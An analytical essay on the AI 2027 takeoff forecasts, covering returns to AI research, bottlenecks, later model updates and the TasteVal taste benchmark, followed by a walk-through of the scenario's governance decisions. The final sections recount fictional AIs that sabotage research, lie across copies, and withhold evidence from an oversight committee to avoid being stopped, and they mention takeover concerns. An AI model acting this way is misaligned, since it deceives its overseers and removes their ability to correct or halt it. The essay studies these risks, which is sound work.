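The length of the takeoff therefore depends heavily on whether experiments have to grow along with the models. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. If they could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand experiments with the compute that one takes now. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, however, extrapolation removes the bottleneck only if it keeps improving as the models grow. The supplement's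 answer about taste amounts to a prediction that it will keep improving.

Some better algorithms are useful only with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the first stage of training become 2.5 times more efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. In the extreme case they describe, a better algorithm helps only if the company has enough training compute to exploit it, so capabilities would eventually stop improving without new chips. This is a serious problem for a forecast that holds compute fixed, though a company would probably keep adding chips during the year.

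In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) calculate that accounting for compute bottlenecks cuts the effective returns to research by a factor of about three, to below 1. Progress would then accelerate only if r, the returns before this adjustment, were above about 3. They propose testing the assumptions with experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

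### Ideas get harder to find

Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones are harder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from AI: removing duplicate text from training data, and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. Both brought large gains but can't be discovered again. Progress accelerates only if AIs become productive enough to outpace the growing difficulty, which is what an r above 1 means.

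Kokotajlo and Lifland's median inputs imply an r of about 4. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. The difference comes mainly from what they count as progress. Davidson asks how much less compute modern algorithms need to match an old AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also ask how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match a modern AI, which could be a far larger number. They point out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. Similarly, an old algorithm might never reach some new abilities, however much compute it had. Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think that is too little.

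The argument gives a good reason to expect r to be higher than efficiency data alone suggest, but not a reason to put it at 4 rather than 2 or 3. The published estimates that Tadepalli compares are mostly lower. They include one from computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), and one by Davidson and Houlden (2025) in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Evidence |
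|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 4 | none given | Guess about human-only time |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Cost of running and training models |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |

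According to Chan and colleagues, these estimates of r may be too high because they come from years in which compute grew rapidly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have required more chips. The estimates may also be too low because most of them ignore improvements made after a model's initial training.

A lower r can still produce a rapid takeoff. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's three estimates of r, which range from about 1.2 to 1.9. They assume that AI has fully automated AI research and nothing else slows it down. Software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, roughly its recent pace, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times faster than at the start. In the supplement, by contrast, the SAR makes research 25 times faster, and that multiplier reaches 2,000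 about half a year later.

Davidson's own forecast was also slower. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who described the work before its publication, reported that he gave a 50% chance that full automation would compress three years of normal AI progress into one. Three years of progress is an increase of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by software efficiency. The threefold speedup is much smaller than the supplement's multipliers, though the two aren't directly comparable because normal progress includes growth in compute.

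In the supplement's method, r is about 2.3 if it takes 10 years instead of 5 to get from an AI equal to the median researcher to an SAR. If the first step also takes twice as much research, the formula gives the 2.7 years in the first table. An r of 1.2 would make the takeoff much longer still.

Tadepalli argues that a single r fails to distinguish an AI's capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If an AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same compute over more of them. If it only becomes more efficient, progress is limited by how fast humans can do the remaining tasks.

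The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion, and they do in 49% of the simulation's runs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are so uncertain. An explosion occurs in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it doesn't resolve the previous objection.

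This gives Kokotajlo and Lifland's case for a high r only partial support. Capability seems to improve quickly, but in Tadepalli's model fast capability gains can't make up for slow efficiency gains. However, the model counts doing the same task better as a gain in efficiency, and its main measure, the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test, would hardly capture superhuman research taste.

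Cunningham and colleagues look at the feedback from existing AI instead. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They roughly calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people if each extra point made research 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a gain of 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% per point, below the 15% needed, and the reported speedup is probably too high. But the feedback seems to be getting stronger, and the calculation is about AIs that still fall short of a superhuman coder.

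### Some steps may not get faster

Under Amdahl's law, if collecting data from people takes 10% of researchers' time and gets no faster, research can become at most ten times faster. For research to become 2,000 times faster, no more than 0.05% of the original work could stay at its old speed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law assumes researchers keep doing the same tasks. If running experiments takes half of their time and AIs can't make that part faster, the law limits the overall speedup to a factor of 2. But if AIs choose experiments so well that each is worth ten of the old ones, the company needs only a tenth as many, and research can go more than ten times faster.

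The reply works for tasks that researchers could repeat less often with better judgment, but not for a task that the company must do at least once and can't hurry. Chan and colleagues note, for example, that training a leading model can take three months or more. The forecast allows only about two months for the whole step from SIAR to ASI. In the story, OpenBrain mostly avoids this delay by continuing to train the same model instead of starting again. More efficient training could also shorten the runs, but nobody knows how far either approach can go. If each of the three steps needed a new three-month run and other research stopped in the meantime, the takeoff would take 1.6 years instead of 0.85.

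Amdahl's law applies less strictly if abundant work on some tasks can partly make up for scarce work on others. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and its labor is unlimited. Without any such compensation, research effort can increase at most tenfold. Tadepalli instead uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 from GATE, which gives a limit of about 370-fold. The limit rises above 2,000-fold once AI can do 95% of the tasks. A few slow tasks therefore needn't keep the multiplier low if AI soon learns to do nearly all the others.

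The same problem can arise inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-part process in which AI can improve only one part. If each part uses half of the computation, even eliminating one part's share only doubles the overall efficiency. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run more efficiently, and less with designing new kinds of models. Progress could then come in spurts, accelerating rapidly and then stalling until AI gets better at the harder parts.

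Other fields may need slow feedback from the outside world. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a blog essay on AI 2027, gives an example from Waymo, the self-driving car company. Waymo rented a parking lot in San Francisco for its idle cars, which then honked at one another in the middle of the night. The developers evidently discovered this problem only after putting many cars on the road. The AIs in the story have little time to learn from such surprises, or from experts in other fields.

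This objection applies most to the step from SIAR to ASI, where Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on research skills carrying over to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could accelerate first in fields such as programming and mathematics, where it can check its answers quickly, while progress elsewhere remains slow. A company might then go from its first SC to an SIAR within a year, as forecast, but need several more years to reach ASI.

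## What does the authors' later model say about a one-year takeoff?

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the supplement with a single simulation that forecasts both when the takeoff starts and how long it lasts. *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that, with Lifland's inputs, the simulation gives a 38% chance that the time from SC to ASI is no longer than the supplement's median. In the supplement, that chance was 50% by definition. A takeoff of about a year is still a likely outcome in the new model, but faster than its median.

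### Three stages

The first stage of the model ends with the automated coder (AC), an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff while using 5% of the company's compute. The December version estimates when the AC will arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of the coding tasks AIs can complete, measured by how long they take humans. The second stage runs from the AC to the SAR. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AC's research taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. In the third stage, AIs do all the research and improve themselves until they reach ASI.

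These milestones are less demanding than the supplement's. An AC only has to match the coders a company already has, without the SC's 30-fold advantages in speed and numbers. The new SAR drops those requirements too. The time from AC to ASI therefore includes the time it takes to get from AC to SC. If that took a company six months, a 12-month takeoff from SC to ASI would appear in the new forecasts as 18 months.

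The same formulas apply in all three stages. At any moment, the company's research effort is the number of experiments it can run multiplied by its research taste. The number of experiments depends on coding labor and chips, and extra coding labor soon stops helping. Lifland told AXRP that in the model, unlimited coding labor with today's taste and chips would make research perhaps 15 times faster. Accumulated research effort makes software more efficient. Multiplying software efficiency by training compute gives the AIs' capability, and more capable AIs have better taste, so the cycle repeats.

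In the later model, unlike in the supplement, the company can keep buying chips. If its software research stalls, it can still progress by training larger models and running more experiments, so fewer takeoffs last many decades. The new forecast gives less probability than the supplement to both very fast and very slow takeoffs. The AI Futures Project thinks the forecast still underestimates the chance of a takeoff finishing within ten years, because the model leaves out AIs that design chips, build them or speed up the rest of the economy.

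### When each gain comes sooner than the last

The fastest takeoffs in the model usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which research keeps accelerating through better taste alone, without more chips or better coding. Lifland told AXRP that this depends on two numbers, beta and M, both measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Beta is how much the total amount of research must grow to make software ten times more efficient. M is how much that efficiency gain then raises research effort by improving the AIs' taste. Progress accelerates if M is greater than beta.

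With Lifland's median inputs, beta is 0.315 and M is 0.248. Ten to the power 0.315 is 2.07, so each tenfold gain takes 2.07 times as much new research as the one before. Ten to the power 0.248 is 1.77, so the company does research only 1.77 times faster after each gain. Because the research needed grows more than the speed, each gain takes 17% longer than the last. The table compares this case with an invented one in which M is about twice as high, assuming that the first tenfold gain takes a year.

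| | M below beta (median inputs) | M above beta (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| M | 0.248 | 0.5 |
| Growth in research needed per gain | 2.07 times | 2.07 times |
| Growth in research effort per gain | 1.77 times | 3.16 times |
| First tenfold gain | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 14.0 months | 7.8 months |
| Third | 16.3 months | 5.1 months |
| Fourth | 19.1 months | 3.3 months |

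Dividing M by beta gives r, the returns to research, which is 0.79 in the new model's median case. That is below the threshold of 1, whereas every version of r in the supplement was well above it. Each doubling of research speed takes 20% more time than the one before in the new model's median case, compared with about 30% less in the supplement.

The AI Futures Project attributes most of this change to a lower estimate of how quickly AIs' research taste improves. The supplement had in effect derived that rate from its guess of four years for the first step. The new model estimates it from how quickly AIs have moved from ordinary to top human performance in other fields, on the assumption that research taste will follow a similar course. It then uses researchers' opinions about how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than a median one. This is better evidence than a single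 guess, but it isn't a measurement of research taste.

The uncertainty is large. M exceeds beta in 38% of the simulations (coincidentally also the chance of a takeoff as short as the supplement's median), and 17% accelerate at least as strongly as in the supplement. Without a taste-only singularity, the company can still reach ASI because it keeps adding chips and improving its coding, but usually takes longer.

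### The odds of a year

Lifland published both the model's odds with his inputs and his own odds after adjusting for what the model leaves out.

| Time from AC to ASI | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's adjusted view |
|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 26% | 30% |
| Under three years | 43% | 60% |

The adjustment barely changes the chance of a one-year takeoff, but it raises the chance of a takeoff within three years from below 50% to above 50%. Lifland gives two main reasons for the adjustment. AIs could speed up chip production and the wider economy soon enough to matter, and a company with abundant AI labor could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Both are plausible, but neither is in the model's equations, so the forecast still relies heavily on judgment.

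Kokotajlo also moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones, and says he "just eyeballed" the resulting distribution. He trusts the model less on the takeoff's speed than on its start date. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a reader who had discussed the model with Lifland reported that Kokotajlo's median estimate for the time from AC to ASI was 1.5 years and Lifland's was two years. The model's median run with Lifland's inputs took five years.

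Lifland gave the same two-year median on AXRP, with perhaps a one in five chance of more than ten years. Scott Alexander, another co-author of AI 2027, gives a longer median for a similar gap, from AI that can do 90% of knowledge work to AI that clearly outclasses the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he puts the chance that this takes less than a year at 25%, and less than four years at 50%.

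### The start date moved back, then forward

With median inputs, the new model at first put the superhuman coder (SC), which starts the takeoff, in December 2031, five years later than one version of the model behind AI 2027's dates. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to smaller speedups from AIs that are not yet SCs, and the rest, in roughly equal parts, to updated inputs, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for chips to run experiments.

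Part of the change corrected a mistake. The old model assumed that if AIs made research twice as fast, software efficiency would also grow twice as fast indefinitely, as though discoveries never got harder. This mistake affected the start date but not the takeoff supplement. Lifland told AXRP that one critic, Peter Johnson, had led him to problems in the timelines model. He said another, the blogger titotal, had also made some good points, but he rejected titotal's doubts about the value of such forecasting.

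Lifland has other regrets about AI 2027. He now thinks a close race between several companies is more likely than one clear leader, and that the team could have foreseen this from how evenly compute was spread. The scenario drew far more attention than he expected, but it prompted fewer good alternative scenarios than he had hoped.

During 2026 the start date moved forward again.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
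|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR (new definition) | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. Both forecasters concluded that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as they had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AC would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

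In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to date the AC, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, slightly earlier than the April estimates. For the second new method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it, and that this gain doubled every five months. He put the speedup at the AC milestone at 20, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys showed the speedup rising much faster, from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and taking them at face value would put the AC in 2027. Kokotajlo thinks employees probably overestimate the benefit, but that this would exaggerate the growth only if the bias had been increasing. He chose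 the slower doubling partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think the gain is growing more slowly than the surveys suggest.

The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, and that this speedup came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 story. They all now expect an SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast among them, and he gave a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029.

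However, METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, with the same 80% share, AI would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, roughly the speedup AI 2027 depicts in early 2026. The five-month lead therefore depends on the middle of METR's range being about right, and that range is for a single company.

Other forecasters also reacted strongly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. This is a notable change for Christiano, who once wrote a well-known argument for a slow takeoff. Mowshowitz also reports that many people are sceptical.

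### The length changed less

Revisions to the length of the takeoff were smaller and went in both directions. In April, Kokotajlo changed some inputs, which made the takeoff slightly faster. In August, the team made it somewhat slower by requiring the simulated company to train a new model before it could benefit from better algorithms. Earlier versions left out this delay, and including it removes some of the very fast takeoffs.

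Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland as a third forecaster in August, set limits on the time from an AC to an AI that matches top experts at nearly every cognitive task. A quarter of the simulated runs have a minimum of six months, to allow for unknown steps that nobody can speed up. Each run also has a maximum, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, to allow for AIs that build more chips.

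The team also estimates the takeoff's length by comparing real progress with the story. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the story predicted. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year and a half. By August the figure had risen to between 70% and 90%. But these comparisons cover the years before the takeoff, when humans still do most of the research, so they provide little evidence of how quickly AIs would improve one another afterwards.

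In the model, takeoff tends to be shorter when it starts earlier. Among only the simulations that reach an SC in 2027, 35% accelerated more strongly than the supplement's median case, about twice the share in all simulations. One reason is that companies can add chips faster in the 2020s than later. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one of its authors tested this by delaying the AC to around January 2040 in two ways. The time to ASI was four years and two months in both cases, compared with the 2.7 years a reader had found with an earlier start. By this logic, the November forecasts should also shorten the expected takeoff. Kokotajlo is unsure, because a later takeoff would begin with far more chips and so might be extremely fast.

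Since August, the forecasts have explicitly assumed that companies go as fast as the technology allows. They estimate how short the takeoff could be if no company or government chose to slow it down.

### A test of research taste

When the model came out, Kokotajlo expected the following year to bring little new evidence about takeoff speed. Lifland told AXRP that hardly anyone had publicly studied how quickly AIs' research taste improves as they become more capable, although it was the most important input for a very fast takeoff. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured part of that input.

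TasteVal has eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI under test reads the task, proposes an experiment and interprets the results. A second AI, the same in every run, writes the experiment code. Each run gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to attempt the tasks with the same AI programmer and computing time. The best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

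The main result is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches with 10, the model's multiplier is 2. This is very close to research taste in the AI Futures Model, where taste multiplies the value of each experiment. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run. The best models' multiplier had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

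Kokotajlo had assumed that taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on TasteVal it had recently doubled every 4.6. Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into the AI Futures Model and kept Kokotajlo's August inputs for everything else. This raises M by about three quarters, raises the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%, and moves the median date for ASI from mid-2030 to late 2028. Kokotajlo's median for the AC was then around the first half of 2028, so the gap between the two median dates would shrink from about two years to well under one. Such gaps are only a rough guide to the length of a takeoff. Lifland's median dates for the AC and for an AI that matches top experts were once three years apart, but his median for the time between them was 1.25 years.

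They also added taste to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, in which AI's feedback on research was too weak to sustain itself. With the TasteVal rate, the feedback sustains itself across most of the plausible range if AIs direct all the experiments and no research money goes to humans. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, the feedback sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and only while experiments take less than about 30% of spending.

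These results depend on a trend that is ten months old. If the multiplier kept doubling every 3 months, it would pass 10 about six months after Opus 5.5. At the earlier rate, it would take two and a half years. In the same data, the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. AIs are therefore getting much faster at matching a good researcher's results, but only gradually better at surpassing them. The supplement's last steps require AIs to go far beyond what a good researcher would achieve.

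TasteVal also leaves out a large part of research taste, since its tasks supply the problem, whereas a researcher at a frontier company has to decide which problems are worth solving. The tasks are small, and models get a quick, reliable score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a truly new component, but neither did the human experts' submissions, so this finding doesn't show that the AIs did worse than people on these tasks. It does leave open whether either trend would continue once progress required new ideas.

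### Three months before the supplement's starting point

The supplement assumes a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027. As of December 2026, no AI meets that standard, and none is known to meet the weaker standard for an automated coder (AC). In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, far from the 20-fold speedup he thinks an AC implies. An SC by March would require a very large jump in three months, but an AC could plausibly arrive later in 2027.

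AI engineering and research taste have also advanced more evenly than AI 2027 predicted. In the story, Agent-2's engineering is far ahead of its research taste. Opus 5.5 already designs experiments better than strong human researchers, at least on small and well-defined problems, before AIs have fully taken over coding. If that carries over to research at full scale, an AC would arrive with much of the taste an SAR needs, and the step from AC to SAR could take far less than the four years of human work in the supplement. This would shorten the early part of the takeoff, but it has less bearing on the steps from SAR to ASI, where most of the disagreement lies.

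A takeoff of "about a year" was therefore plausible in the authors' December 2025 forecasts, but faster than the median. It may have been close to Kokotajlo's median, since his 1.5 years from an AC would be about one year from an SC if the two milestones were six months apart. Lifland's median was longer, and his inputs to the model alone implied several years. Evidence from 2026 favors a shorter takeoff than those forecasts. If taste keeps improving at its recent rate in real research, a year or less would again be the most reasonable central estimate.

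## Who makes which decision during the year, in the scenario?

Between March 2027 and September 2028, OpenBrain's leaders and the American President make nearly all the important decisions in the scenario. From October 2027, they share some of these decisions with an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Congress issues subpoenas and pays displaced workers, but it decides nothing about the AIs.

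### The contract and the people who know

Much of the government's hold over OpenBrain comes from a contract the Department of Defense signs with the company in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research. The department uses an Other Transaction Authority, which frees an agency from most of the normal rules for government purchases. The contract is public, but OpenBrain draws little attention to it. Kokotajlo and colleagues are not at all confident that a real collaboration would take this form, and say they chose it only to be specific. In 2027 the White House uses the contract to demand better security and stricter vetting of staff, and finally to get seats in the company's management.

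In January 2027 about 250 people know the full capabilities of Agent-2, not counting Chinese spies. Of these, 200 work at OpenBrain, including 140 who make the AIs more capable and 10 who work on alignment. The other 50 are government officials, none of them from Congress or the courts. They come from the White House, the Departments of Defense and Energy, the federal cybersecurity agency and the AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models.

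OpenBrain briefs the government in February because the executive branch is practically the only body that could still stop it. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to do so. OpenBrain also hopes that a friendly White House will cut red tape, override state laws and perhaps slow down its competitors. A staff memo offers the President options up to full nationalization. His advisers, who are tech industry leaders, argue against nationalization, and he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract.

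All of this happens before the first superhuman coder, Agent-3, so the takeoff begins with Congress already on the outside.

### March to September 2027

| Month | Decision | Who knew | Who decided | Legal instrument | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Keep Agent-3 for internal use | OpenBrain and some officials | OpenBrain | None | The public |
| May | Tighten security, but let the work continue | The President, his advisers and other cleared officials | The President and his advisers | The defense contract | Allies, most of the government, the public |
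| July | Refuse to slow OpenBrain down | The White House and the companies | The President | None | Rival companies |
| August | Draw up plans for losing the lead or losing control | Small groups of officials | The White House | Defense Production Act, held in reserve | Congress, rival companies, the public |
| September | Keep using Agent-4 despite the warning signs | The safety team and company leaders | Company leaders | None | Congress, allies, the public |

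In May the President and his advisers see an early version of Agent-3. They agree that human-level AI is probably imminent but disagree about what would follow, so they concentrate on security. Under the contract, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models must have a security clearance within two months. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their positions. So do some employees who sympathize with AI safety, because the company fears they would leak. The British government learns nothing about Agent-3, although OpenBrain had agreed to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them. The company defined deployment as release to outsiders, and Agent-3 stays in-house.

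In July the other American AI companies see that they can no longer compete and push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the companies are too late because OpenBrain already has the President's support. OpenBrain has been building that support since at least February, while its rivals and the public have known little about its best models.

OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved human-level AI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. Outside evaluators get only a week with it before the release. One trains it further on public data about biological weapons and finds it alarmingly good at instructing amateurs to make them. OpenBrain releases it anyway, relying on the model's resistance to manipulation and on keeping it on the company's own servers. 60% of the public disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve.

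By August AIs are plainly doing most of the AI research, and the White House begins to treat this as an emergency. It tightens chip export restrictions, orders OpenBrain to further limit its internet connections, and wiretaps the company's employees. It also gives some close allies limited access to Agent-3 and offers the public job training and unemployment insurance.

Officials also make contingency plans. One would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over private industry for national defense, to take data centers from rival companies and give them to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this would be a political and legal nightmare if the companies' chief executives resisted, but that the government might win them over by bringing them into the project. The Pentagon draws up a plan to attack Chinese data centers. A much smaller group considers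 what to do if an AI escapes human control, and the government and OpenBrain agree to install an emergency shutdown system. Diplomats outline an arms control treaty, but officials prefer to increase America's lead.

In September the safety team, suspecting sabotage, asks the company to suspend Agent-4. Company leaders are interested, but they keep using Agent-4 because they consider the evidence circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

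### The leak, the committee and the vote

The public first hears about Agent-4 when the safety team's memo leaks in October. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team, but AI 2027 doesn't describe what comes of the subpoenas. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

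The White House responds by amending its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, a joint management committee of company leaders and several government employees. This requires no new law, only the agreement of the government and the company. AI 2027 explains in its summary that OpenBrain's leaders accept closer government involvement because they want to stay on good terms with the President. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs down after intense employee protests. It then tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established oversight.

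The new committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. The worried researchers argue for stopping because Agent-4 may be misaligned, the whole project depends on it, and years of progress are happening in weeks. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last moment. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise: Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

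The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, so the difference is two members' votes. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but they don't say how the company's and the government's representatives each voted. They add in their summary that the people deciding, OpenBrain's leaders and senior defense officials, would lose a lot of power by slowing down. Congress and the public can pressure the ten members but can't vote.

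### What a month of debate costs

With a progress multiplier of 50, a week of debate is long enough for about a year of algorithmic progress, and a month is long enough for a little over four years. The table applies the same calculation to other points in the race ending. Its last two multipliers are those Kokotajlo and Lifland assign to the milestones OpenBrain reaches in those months.

| Date | Multiplier | Algorithmic progress in a week | Algorithmic progress in a month |
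|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 4 | 4 weeks | 4 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | 10 weeks | 10 months |
| August 2027 | 25 | 6 months | 2 years |
| September 2027 | 50 | 1 year | 4 years |
| November 2027 | 250 | 5 years | 21 years |
| December 2027 | 2,000 | 38 years | 167 years |

A decision that would have lost four months of progress in March loses four years of it in September. The story gives no multiplier on algorithmic progress for July, but if it was about 16, the four months from June to September contain about 100 months' worth of progress. That would put more than eight years of research between the President's briefing in May and the leak in October.

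These figures cover only algorithms. Growth in computing power doesn't speed up, so AI progress as a whole is only about 25 times faster in September. At that rate, AI advances during a month of debate by about as much as it would in two years at the normal pace.

The vote to slow down delays ASI by only four months, from December 2027 to April 2028, but it triples the time between the vote and ASI, from two months to six. Research is also much slower in the first of those months, because Agent-4 can speed it up 70 times and Safer-1, the more transparent model that replaces it, barely 20 times. A month with Safer-1 therefore contains less than two years of algorithmic progress instead of almost six.

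Progress speeds up again in early 2028. In January OpenBrain has a model about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, and in February Safer-3 reaches a multiplier of 200. A month then brings almost 17 years of algorithmic progress, about three times as much as when the committee voted to slow down. The decisions about China and the election come next, during this faster period.

### After the vote to continue

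In the race ending, OpenBrain announces extra safety measures, which amount to a change to the Spec and some quick retraining. In November it begins using Agent-5 internally. China offers large concessions for a pause, and most Americans favor talks, but the President agrees with OpenBrain's leaders that there is no reason to stop while America is winning.

The Oversight Committee still exists, but it no longer has reliable information. Agent-5 understands what evidence would make the members stop the project and makes sure they never see any. They are delighted with its proposals for weapons research and cyberattacks on China, and OpenBrain gives it more autonomy.

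The most powerful members of Congress finally get access to Agent-5 in December 2027, along with Cabinet officials and military leaders. They are its users, not its overseers, and many come to rely on its advice for hours every day. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. In mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs human permission for high-level decisions, but officials almost always do as it recommends.

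### After the vote to slow down

| Date | Decision | Who knew | Who decided | Legal instrument | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | Close five rival AI projects and pool their computing power | The White House and the companies | The President, with the companies' consent | Defense Production Act | Congress, the courts |
| November 2027 | Control changes to the Spec | The committee | The committee | Its own rules | Congress, the public |
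| February 2028 | Try to defeat China instead of making a deal | The President, his advisers and the committee | The President | None specified | Congress, allies |
| March 2028 | Give both major parties equal help from AI | The committee | The committee | Its own rules | Congress, voters, smaller parties |

After the vote, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate, so they have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, and shuts Agent-4 down only after they catch isolated copies telling contradictory lies.

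The only legislation the story shows Congress passing in this period provides a few payments to workers who have lost their jobs, similar to those made during the COVID pandemic. The payments help people live with the effects of AI but don't change who controls it.

The slowdown erases OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent, so the President looks for more computing power. He negotiates with the leaders of the next five American AI companies, who want to keep their power and distrust OpenBrain's safety record. They agree not to sue and to accept token payments for their computing power. In return, they and much of their staff join the project. The President then uses the Defense Production Act to end their attempts to build human-level AI and to have them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the companies' cooperation makes this politically and legally possible.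 It also means no court has to rule on his use of the Act.

The merger enlarges the Oversight Committee, which now has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and its former rivals, and five to ten government officials. Of these ten to twenty people, the President is the only one the story identifies as an elected official.

The committee's most important power is over the Spec, which determines whose orders the AIs obey. Until November, its wording is vague but seems to put company leaders at the top. Some committee members are fantasizing about taking over the world, a danger AI 2027 discusses in an appendix on power grabs. The new rules make this harder to do in secret. Any change to the Spec needs the full committee's approval. A project leader's orders override those of other people in the project, but orders that the committee has formally approved override those of any single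 leader. The Spec also emphasizes that AIs shouldn't help anyone change the goals of future AIs without approval. Every member can read the records of all conversations with the AIs, except those of ordinary customers, so that nobody can get superhuman help in plotting against the others.

These rules protect the members from one another but give people outside the committee no say. In March 2028 the members discuss but mostly avoid answering three questions: whether the Spec should balance everyone's interests, whether "everyone" includes people outside America, and whether the world needs safeguards against the committee itself.

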